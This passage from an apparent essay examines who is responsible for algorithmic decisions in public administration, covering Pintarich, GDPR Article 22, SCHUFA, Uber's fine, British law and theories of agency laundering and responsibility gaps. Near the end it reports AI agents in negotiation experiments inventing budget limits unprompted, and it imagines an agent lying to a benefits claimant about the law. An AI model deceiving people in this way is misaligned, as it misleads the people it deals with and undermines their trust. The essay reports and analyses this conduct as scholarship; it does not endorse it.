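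A tool's influence can change as officials get used to it. In both Kentucky and Virginia it faded as judges went back to their old habits or paid less attention to the scores. These judges could fall back on years of experience without scores. An official who has used the software since her first day has no earlier habits to return to, so her reliance on it may grow. Measuring a tool's influence only once, soon after its introduction, could therefore overstate its long-term influence in an established court and understate it in an office with high staff turnover.

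## Who made the decision in law

When a claimant challenges the loss of her benefit, a judge has to determine whether there was a decision, which body must answer for it and what rights she has, without waiting for researchers to establish how far a score influenced the official. Courts and legislators have done this without a theory of agency, but they have defined "decision" in very different ways.

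### A letter without a decision

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request, Celantano, spoke to Pintarich, typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter thanked Pintarich for promising to pay "your outstanding account" and agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed most of the interest.

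Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, so it couldn't reverse that decision. Two of the three appeal judges rejected this argument in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). They agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would clear the whole debt, but held that a decision to cancel interest required someone to reach a conclusion through "a mental process" and then express it outwardly. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve such a large sum, and he meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the request. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty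 after High Court bid fails*.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the letter was a decision. He asked whether the officer had acted within the office's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, then signs without noticing the typist's mistake. He worried that an office could disown what it had told people by pointing to a difference between the official's thoughts and the letter. Neither the recipient nor a bank that relies on the letter to lend money can check those thoughts. Kerr expected the problem to grow, since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk and involved people only if someone asked for a review. He wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static".

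The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but considered the circumstances unusual. They also said their general test might not apply to every issue. This limits what the case implies for more advanced systems. The template didn't assess Pintarich's request, and the officer whose job was to assess it hadn't finished. That differs from a system an agency has set up to decide such requests, which legislators can provide for in advance. Kerr gave the example of Australia's business names law, under which a computer program's decision can count as the agency's own. Without such a law, a strict reading of the majority's test would leave it unclear whether an unattended system that cancels a debt has legally cancelled it.

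The majority's reasoning resembles the most radical reply to the argument from exclusion, the reply that software can produce an output without anybody deciding anything. Here it helped the tax office and cost the citizen a large sum. Kerr avoided that result by attributing the decision to the Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, whose name was on the letter, rather than to the computer.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

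EU data protection law gives "decision" a much wider meaning. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, controls what organisations may do with personal data. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or affect her to a similar degree.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions that allow an organisation to make an automated decision about a person: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own. Benefits offices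 mostly need such a law, because they have no contract with claimants, and someone who depends on a payment can hardly refuse consent freely.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) covers how this applies to government. In it, the Dutch data protection regulator advised the government on its tax software. The regulator counts a system's choice as a decision whenever the choice has consequences for an individual. Otherwise, it argues, a computer could seriously affect someone who would have no protection because there had been no "decision". Under this definition, a decision does not need the mental process that the Australian judges required.

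The duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process the data. This is so even when a regulator refers to a system's "choices", a word that a supporter of algorithmic agency might welcome. The wide meaning of "decision" gives people more protection from organisations without making software answerable for anything.

The regulator's advice concerns software that scores tax returns for risk, sends some to officials for checking and issues a tax assessment on the rest with no human involvement. In the regulator's view, the software profiles everyone, because if it marks 1% of returns as risky, it has profiled the other 99% as low-risk. Selection for an ordinary check doesn't change a taxpayer's legal position, and the extra time it takes doesn't normally affect the taxpayer significantly. An automatic assessment does have a legal effect.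 Dutch law lets public bodies automate such decisions unless they are based on profiling, so the legality of millions of assessments depends on whether they are.

The regulator concluded that they are not, because the profile determines only whether an official looks at the return, and the amount of tax is a separate decision. This is reasonable if the calculation would be the same without the profile, though a critic could object that the profile is the reason nobody checks the result. The invented benefits office couldn't use this argument for the 40 claims a month that score above 90, because the score itself stops those payments. A Dutch office would therefore need specific legislation to do the same.

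Even when a selection leads to a proper human check, the tax authority may automatically store the result or share it for other purposes. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, thinks this will quickly count as a significant effect, which would also need specific legislation. The regulator hadn't investigated whether the authority was breaking the law, but in its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) it urged the authority to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22.

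Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* explains that the package would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also clarify that an organisation may rely on automation alone even if a human could have made the decision. The package was still a proposal in August 2026.

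### When a score counts as the decision

Organisations could easily avoid Article 22 if one produced a score and another had an employee sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and supplies it to banks. A person whose loan application had failed asked the agency to explain the score and received only a general account of the method. SCHUFA argued that it supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

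The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. They relied on a finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, they reasoned, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). SCHUFA could then say that its score was only preparation, and the bank could say that a person had signed the refusal. The bank couldn't explain the score anyway, because only SCHUFA knew how it was calculated.

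The ruling comes closer to recognising steering than any other rule covered here. The banks were formally free to lend to people with low scores, but the judges looked at what banks did in practice and treated the score as the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a government office that buys scores from an outside firm. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection regulator compared the credit agency to AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*.

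But the ruling doesn't require anyone to measure influence. An office can seem to draw strongly on a score that changes few outcomes. In the invented office, for example, the experienced staff would have made nearly all the same decisions without the score. If officials in another office suspend payment on 60% of flagged claims, but would have suspended 20% without the software, the score has far more influence there. Yet a court might hesitate to say that those officials draw strongly on recommendations they reject 40% of the time.

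The ruling also applies regardless of why the bank follows the score. A bank that has tested the score and found it accurate may draw on it just as strongly as a bank whose staff follow it without thinking. This makes sense in data protection law, since an applicant needs an explanation in both cases, but it means the ruling covers justified reliance as well as steering. The ruling also places the duties on SCHUFA, a company, and would be just as effective if everyone agreed that the score was only a number.

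### Reviews in name only

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to add a person to the process. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo notes.

The Dutch regulator has tried to specify what a meaningful review involves. In its advice on tax software, it said that an official must understand how the selection process works and how it shapes the final decision. In its draft guidance of March 2025, it added that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. The final version, published that July, also requires them to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper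 on meaningful human intervention*.

Requiring officials to understand an algorithm can conflict with protecting their judgement by hiding its ratings from them. The DWP staff who review benefit advances never see the risk ratings, so they can't be steered by them, but they also can't assess whether the model was right to select a request. The Dutch standard suits an official who has to decide whether to accept a recommendation, but knowing about the model could do more harm than good when an official is supposed to judge the request afresh.

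In August 2026 the regulator enforced Article 22 against a private company whose decisions nobody had reviewed, fining Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that such decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

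The fine doesn't settle how thorough that look must be. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, describes the finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) as "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. Euronext reports that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already dealt with token review in a separate case brought by Uber drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records that in April 2023 the court rejected Uber's defence that it had a human in the loop, because the reviews were "only a symbolic act". Judges who took the same approach to the invented benefits office would have to find out what the official does with a flagged claim, not just whether her screen has a button for overruling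 the software.

### The British rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten Article 22. The new Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026, reverse the default, so an organisation may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions about people if it provides certain safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

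*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the safeguards in Article 22C. The person affected must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which Article 22A defines as decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets the government make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

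The two sets of rules would apply to suspensions in the invented office as follows.

| How the office suspends a payment | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| The software suspends it before anyone looks | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed, with the four safeguards |
| An official approves the suspension without considering it | The same, because a token review doesn't count | The same, because the involvement isn't meaningful |
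| An official weighs the score and the file | Usually outside Article 22, though SCHUFA might apply if the office draws strongly on the score | Outside the safeguards |

British courts may take account of SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the ruling came after Brexit.

The third row shows the gap that concerns Huq. If the cleaner's claim had scored 93, the software would have stopped her payment and she would have all four rights. But her claim scored 82. Suppose the official reads the file and the employer's letter but suspends the payment anyway for fear of blame. The official's involvement is probably meaningful, so the cleaner has none of the rights in Article 22C, even though the model picked out her claim and recommended the suspension. She can still appeal through the ordinary benefits process and ask for a copy of her data, but neither was designed to test the model.

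Huq calls such arrangements augmented decision-making systems, a term borrowed from the legal scholar Oliver Butler. Butler describes tools that "provide recommendations or initial classifications" for a person to review and act on. The public authority is still legally responsible for the result. Whether the official had good enough grounds for relying on the tool remains an open question.

### A duty to inquire

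Huq thinks judges can answer this with a duty they developed in a dispute over grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. In the 1970s the council in Tameside planned to replace these schools with comprehensives, which take pupils of all abilities. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, with little time left to select pupils for the coming year. The education secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to go ahead with the original plan.

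The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had to establish whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure would be satisfactory. He had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could carry out a tolerable selection without the teachers.

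Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty should cover the AI system as well as the facts of the case. The authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, and the more heavily it relies on the system, the more it may need to find out. In the benefits office, an official would have to look into the cleaner's hours, and somebody would have to check whether the model works for people with irregular earnings. An accuracy figure across all claimants wouldn't be enough, because a model that is accurate for most people can still be wrong about cleaners.

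However, judges give public authorities a lot of discretion. Huq cites a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, in which the High Court explained that the choice of inquiries is mainly up to the authority. A decision isn't unlawful just because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. English lawyers call this the Wednesbury standard, after an earlier case.

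The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient. According to Huq, Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and that judges might examine decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, because what an authority needs to know depends on how it makes its decisions. If it relies heavily on a model, the model's reliability may be so central that ignoring it would be irrational.

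Suppose the benefits office has the software firm's overall accuracy figure but has never tested the model on people with irregular work. Under Craig's approach, a judge could ask fairly directly whether the office had done enough checking. Under Huq's, the judge would ask whether any reasonable office could have thought the overall figure was enough. An office that had seen repeated complaints from cleaners would probably fail both tests. An office with no warning might pass Huq's and fail Craig's, so the choice between them matters most when a fault has not yet been discovered.

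Even if judges accept Huq's argument, the duty gives the cleaner less than Article 22C would. She would have to discover that a model was involved and then bring a court case. If she won, the office would usually have to take the decision again with better information. The duty's advantage is that the office couldn't escape it by showing that an official had taken a meaningful part in the decision.

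### Can people do what the rules require?

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight even more explicitly. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used to assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses Article 14 in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) to help explain that the purpose of human involvement is to protect against the negative effects of algorithmic decision-making.

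The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this duty would apply to most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that rules like these depend on an ability people don't have. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions by software alone, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require human involvement to be meaningful. The documents rarely cite evidence that such oversight works. Green also reviewed research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the tasks the policies give them. Article 14's reference to automation bias illustrates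 his point, because people who know about the bias can still be subject to it.

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it creates "a false sense of security". A firm can sell a tool that is often wrong by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The agency can buy the tool for the same reason, then blame the official when something goes wrong. An oversight rule meant to protect claimants can therefore make it easier for the agency to adopt a system it should have rejected.

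He proposes "institutional oversight" rather than banning algorithms or leaving them unsupervised. This oversight would begin before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. It would then publish this justification, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

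Child welfare staff caught some of the errors in their risk scores and reduced racial disparities, so a defender of oversight could argue that the evidence from working offices is less bleak than Green suggests. But catching some errors doesn't show that staff catch them reliably, and Green's procedure would allow an agency to present this kind of evidence. He and the defender may therefore disagree mainly about who has to prove what, and when.

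Supervising a system is also different from hearing a complaint about it. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm produces its output. An official who hears the cleaner's complaint a week later has a particular reason to look at the file and an explanation that the model never had, so the research on fading attention provides little evidence of how well she would do. Rights to contest a decision may therefore work even where routine supervision fails, provided the reviewer can consider new evidence. The South African grant rules prohibited this until the High Court intervened.

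Public approval also has weaknesses. The Dutch parliament approved the law behind SyRI, and a court later found that the law violated the right to private life. Legislators who want to look tough on fraud may approve a poor system, and the people it will score often find it hard to take part in a consultation.

Still, Green's procedure would require evidence that the other rules don't clearly call for. The head of the invented benefits office would have to show that officials make better decisions with both the score and the file than with the file alone. If she couldn't, the office wouldn't be allowed to use the model, however many officials she assigned to review its recommendations.

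## Whether calling algorithms agents hides human responsibility

Legal rules on automated decisions place duties on organisations, whatever anyone calls the software. But most people who lose a benefit never go to court, and for them the words an office uses may matter more. Suppose the cleaner phones the benefits office to ask why her payment has stopped, and an official tells her the algorithm decided. That answer leaves out who bought the model, who set the threshold at 70 and who designed a form on which officials must give reasons only if they decide to pay. If she accepts it, she may never ask about those people.

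Rehak (2025) makes this objection in general terms in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, arguing that describing AI systems as independent agents "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations", meaning the companies and authorities that program, buy and use them. Part of his case is that these systems have no intentions and no internal representation of their situation. The experiments on language models that List cites make the claim about representation doubtful. But the objection doesn't depend on that claim, because people can also hide behind an undoubted agent, such as a committee.

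### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this "agency laundering", after money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business. They start from the idea that responsible people owe others an account of their reasons. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if she had a duty in that area, her actions are a key part of the explanation, and she had the capacity and information that responsibility requires. A captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship normally meets all these conditions. An autopilot could cause the same wreck, but resenting the autopilot would make no sense.

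On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when all of the following are true:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a process or another person, is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other thing does.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
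5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

Their example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it alone but fears her colleagues' anger, so she appoints a committee of people she knows oppose the subject. When colleagues complain, she replies that the committee decided. The committee members are full agents and really did vote, but she conceals her own part in the result.

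Now suppose another head of department also wants to abolish the subject and knows that any committee would agree. She appoints one because she thinks departments should govern themselves. The committee still abolishes the subject, but Rubel and colleagues hold that this is not laundering. She has to explain why she delegated the decision, and she can do so honestly.

They apply the definition to two public bodies. Houston's school district used software called EVAAS, which estimates teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test results, and dismissed teachers it judged ineffective. In Wisconsin, a judge referred to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016.

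| Condition | Houston school district | Loomis's trial court |
|---|---|---|
| Is responsible for the area | It hires, promotes and dismisses teachers | It sentences offenders |
| Makes something else part of the cause | It uses EVAAS in decisions about staff | The judge cited the COMPAS scores, which plausibly affected the sentence |
| Ascribes good qualities to it | It defends EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress | Using the scores implies that they are useful, reliable and fair |
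| Obscures its own part | Its talk of pupils' progress obscures its choice to dismiss teachers for results they may not control | Doubtful, since the judge also gave reasons of his own |
| Fails to give an adequate account | It tells teachers that they were ineffective, which the scores may not show | No, because the judge had to justify the sentence on other grounds |

The case against Houston rests partly on the difference between pupils' progress and a teacher's contribution to it. Rubel and colleagues cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on the test scores that models like EVAAS use. A supporter of EVAAS could reply that a small effect may still be measurable.

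That reply wouldn't answer the charge of laundering, which is about the explanation teachers received. Each teacher's score depended on everyone else's, so checking one meant recalculating them all, at great expense. The district couldn't show a teacher that her score was right. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go forward. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

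The judge also relied on Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision and on other charges in the case. The supreme court held that when a judge considers COMPAS scores in sentencing, independent factors must support the sentence. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing the scores to carry warnings about their limitations. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this leaves responsibility with the trial judge, who can't justify a sentence to a defendant by pointing to the software.

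They concede that the judge may have found his reasons only after the score had suggested the conclusion. In that case his explanation would have obscured the influence of COMPAS, and the supreme court's rule would do little to reveal it. The rule may even encourage such explanations. It forbids the score from determining the sentence, which is what the score does when it tips a close case, so a judge who follows it in such a case has a motive to play it down. The rule can't ensure that a judge's justification is candid, though it does ensure that somebody has to give one, which Houston's teachers could not count on.

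An honest delegation can be equally hard to tell from a sham. Suppose one benefits office buys a fraud model because its officials were inconsistent, and publishes the model's error rate. Another buys the same model to save money, expecting it to stop many honest people's payments, and tells them only that the model found a risk. The scores could be identical, and outsiders would need internal documents to learn each office's motive. Even then they might disagree, as the judge and the Treasury did about why South Africa kept the bank check on its relief grant. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether an organisation can launder its agency unintentionally. If it can, a claimant doesn't have to prove a motive and can instead check whether the office explains its own choices when she asks.

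People can also hide their responsibility without calling the software an agent. Uber's app used predictions of high prices at busy times to bring out more drivers, which made those prices less likely. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick said of such pricing, "The market is setting the price." Few people think a market is an agent, but his phrase still shifted responsibility away from the company. Avoiding the word "agent" would therefore remove only one of many ways to hide responsibility.

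### Ethics sinks

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for a gap in responsibility that people overlook because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. For example, if the benefits office recorded "the system" as the decision-maker for every automatic suspension, its files would look complete even though nobody had taken responsibility for any of the suspensions.

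They argue that software cannot be responsible, whether or not it is conscious, because nobody can rely on it to keep responding to penalties. Government offices rely on people who respond to penalties. Officials give up much of their freedom to follow their own convictions, and in return get secure careers and little personal blame as long as they follow the rules. This works because officials can be relied on to keep caring about their jobs, status and liberty. Developers can make software respond to penalties too, but its operators can remove that response at any time.

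Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI inevitably creates ethics sinks. They argue that sinks result from design decisions about both the technology and the institution that uses it. For instance, a government can buy a system that keeps a permanent record of each decision, or one that doesn't. The belief that AI can't be accountable may even fulfil itself, because an office that holds it has little reason to demand such records. Their framework has three rules:

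- Maintain clear and just lines of human accountability for any decision that AI affects.
- Ensure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate for their use.
- Introduce AI only where it doesn't prevent the office from implementing the law faithfully or from providing long-term stability.

The rule about stability reflects the view that having many different officials helps because people with different moral outlooks correct one another and question bad instructions. A model that gave every office the same advice could reduce this variety even if it made no more mistakes than the officials did.

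The rule about verification is the hardest to apply to a fraud score. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check an output without understanding how the system produced it. If software highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both. But she can't check a score of 82 this way. Even if an investigation showed that the cleaner was honest, 82 might still have been a reasonable estimate from the information the model had. The office would have to test the model on many claims, including some picked at random, and someone more senior than the official would have to answer for the results.

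Schmitz and Bryson think such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can still read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. This seems too optimistic, since people in Houston could read a dismissal letter and still have no practical way to check the score behind it.

Their argument shows how agent language could help to create an ethics sink, but not how often it does. *No One to Blame* (2026) also warns that users who attribute agency to a system may shift accountability onto it. It quotes an AI researcher who said that the science-fiction idea of an autonomous, conscious system "detracts from the real-life harm". This worry is informed, but it is not a measurement. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary people assign responsibility to both humans and AI, which leaves open whether assigning some to the machine reduces how much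 they assign to humans. Researchers could test this by telling some people that "the algorithm suspended her payment" and others that "the office used an algorithm to suspend her payment", then asking both groups who should explain the decision.

### Moral crumple zones

An organisation can also protect itself by letting people blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines accidents in which people blamed someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about her work, mentions the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

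The Uber case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software had never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. The driver had been looking away from the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But a company should expect a person's attention to fade when her job is to watch a car that rarely needs help, and convicting the driver didn't hold Uber to account for relying on her.

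The official in the benefits office is in a similar position. She gets 24 flagged claims a day but has time to justify paying only seven. If auditors discover that she suspended honest claimants, the head of the office can point out that she was free to pay them. Rubel and colleagues note that an organisation can use a human in the loop to launder its agency, just as it can use software. Schmitz and Bryson's framework rules this out by requiring that the people who answer for decisions have both real discretion and something to lose. Rules that merely require human oversight could make the problem worse, as Green argues.

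Moral crumple zones, in which people with little control over an automated system take the blame for its failures, complicate the objection to calling algorithms agents. Blaming an official protects the head of the office just as blaming the algorithm does. Showing that the official had little control requires describing how the software, the form and the deadlines affected her choices, and Peeters's work encourages this kind of description.

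### The responsibility gap

Human responsibility can be hidden or misplaced only if some human is responsible. Andreas Matthias questioned whether someone always is in a 2004 article that introduced the term "responsibility gap". He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine usually does, but a learning machine can change its own rules while it is running, so its makers and owners can't predict what it will do. In a passage that Rubel and colleagues quote, Matthias writes that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that society then has to ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible.

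One of Matthias's examples is an AI toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues reply that we should look beyond the moment of the injury. A manufacturer that sold a toy capable of knocking over a toddler, without fully testing it, would owe the parents an explanation for that decision. If the manufacturer answered only that machine learning is unpredictable, it would be using the idea of a responsibility gap to launder its agency. Rubel and colleagues don't claim that this argument rules out every responsibility gap.

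Their reply works well for most of the government systems in this debate. Robodebt's formula didn't change while it ran, and a fraud model can stay fixed between retrainings. An office can often predict the pattern of a system's outputs even when nobody can predict a particular one. The head of the benefits office can work out how many honest people will lose their payments if her officials follow every recommendation. She couldn't have known that the cleaner would be among them, but that doesn't excuse her, just as a factory owner who knows his smoke will make some neighbours ill isn't excused by not knowing which ones.

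Sarma goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". She argues that current AI systems can't bear responsibility, so all of it remains with the people who design, deploy and operate them. This conclusion doesn't follow, because an avalanche can't bear responsibility either, and sometimes no human is responsible for one. To show that people are fully responsible for a harm, one has to identify what they should have done differently.

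Elden argued in 2026 that responsibility can fail to arise, which is different from somebody hiding it. The mother whose housing benefit fell because her son had registered at her flat might be an example, if nobody could have foreseen how the civil registry and the benefit software would interact. An investigator could then uncover every fact without finding anyone to blame. Once someone had reported the problem, however, an agency that knew about it and did nothing would be responsible for the next case.

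*The Accountability Horizon* distinguishes "fatalists", who think such gaps can't be resolved, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can deal with them. Which view is more plausible depends partly on what the person affected has lost. An agency can repay the mother without blaming anyone, but that doesn't mean anybody considered her case beforehand. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that leaving some decisions to a machine is unjust even if the machine gets them right, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for them. The argument applies especially where life or liberty is at stake, so it is a stronger reason to keep machines from sentencing people than from calculating housing benefit.

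### Correcting the software or charging its owner

Floridi and Sanders accept that artificial agents aren't responsible for what they do, but think people can still hold them "accountable" by modifying, disconnecting or deleting them. One advantage is that an office can stop the harm before working out who is to blame. Air accident investigators do something similar when they look for causes and leave guilt to the courts.

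But "accountable" here means open to correction, whereas for Rubel and colleagues it means owing an explanation. An office can correct the software by deleting a faulty model without explaining anything. Schmitz and Bryson compare these sanctions to swatting a fly, which nobody would call holding the fly responsible. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, add that people can reprogram or switch off a system without calling it a moral agent, and warn that the label could excuse the responsible party too soon. Floridi and Sanders's theory doesn't require excusing that party, since people can be responsible for what their dogs do even though the dogs aren't. But once an office has withdrawn the model, people may think somebody has already answered for the harm.

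Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take the opposite approach and use a machine's apparent intentions to hold people liable. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of someone's mental state. In a well-known Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he was joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds.

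Gervais and Nay separate whether an AI system is a legal person from whether the law should treat its conduct as intentional and attribute it to somebody. They treat liability rules, regulation and insurance as a third issue. On their view, a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to the company behind it without giving the system any rights or duties. They propose that courts consider the system's autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, its opacity and the risks of the setting. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

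They also tested how purposefully current systems behave. In 50 trials, they asked an AI agent to build a small web server while files, permissions and network connections failed. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents used tactics such as inventing budget limits without being told to.

Suppose the benefits office used a similar agent to negotiate repayments, and the agent falsely told a claimant that the law didn't allow smaller instalments. The firm, the head of the office and the staff could all truthfully say that they hadn't told it to lie. Gervais and Nay would treat the lie as the office's, because an organisation that delegates discretion takes on the risk of how its agent uses that discretion. Calling software an agent can therefore make it harder for people to escape responsibility.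 The law already calls brokers and sales representatives "agents" partly because someone else has to answer for what they do.

It is less clear how far this helps against governments. Much of the argument comes from contract and commercial law, and courts are often reluctant to hold a public body to a promise it had no legal power to make. In Pintarich's tax case, the majority asked whether an officer had reached a decision, not just what the letter had reasonably led him to believe. The factors also show that legal intent can differ greatly from agency. Opacity is a good reason to protect a claimant who can't prove what went wrong, but an opaque fraud score needn't have any goals. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors justify legal treatment without establishing what the system really intends, so a court that applied them would not be confirming that the algorithm was an agent in any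 other sense.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and proposes developing ways to hold an AI system itself accountable, particularly where no owner can be found. There is little reason to do this for government systems, because a public body has usually bought the software and has the legal power to make the decision.

### Agency or influence

Peeters can answer the whole objection with his definition. *The agency of algorithms* defines agency as the power to influence behaviour and decisions, and having that power implies nothing about blame. People who dislike a speed bump complain to the council rather than blame the bump. Naming an algorithm's influence could also draw attention to the people behind it. Someone who notices that a risk score makes officials more likely to suspend payments might well ask who set the threshold, a question they would have little reason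 to ask if they thought the score was a neutral calculation.

Describing software as a mere tool can also protect the people responsible for it. Gervais and Nay discuss a lawsuit against the company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' own creative expression. The court allowed claims about the chatbot's design to proceed without deciding whether it had a mind.

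This is a good defence against the charge that Peeters's definition excuses anyone. But the tradition he borrows from doesn't always separate agency from blame. Fritz and colleagues quote Latour's answer to whether people or guns kill: "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", where "actants" means both people and things. Peeters doesn't have to agree with Latour, but a reader who knows the theory may think he does.

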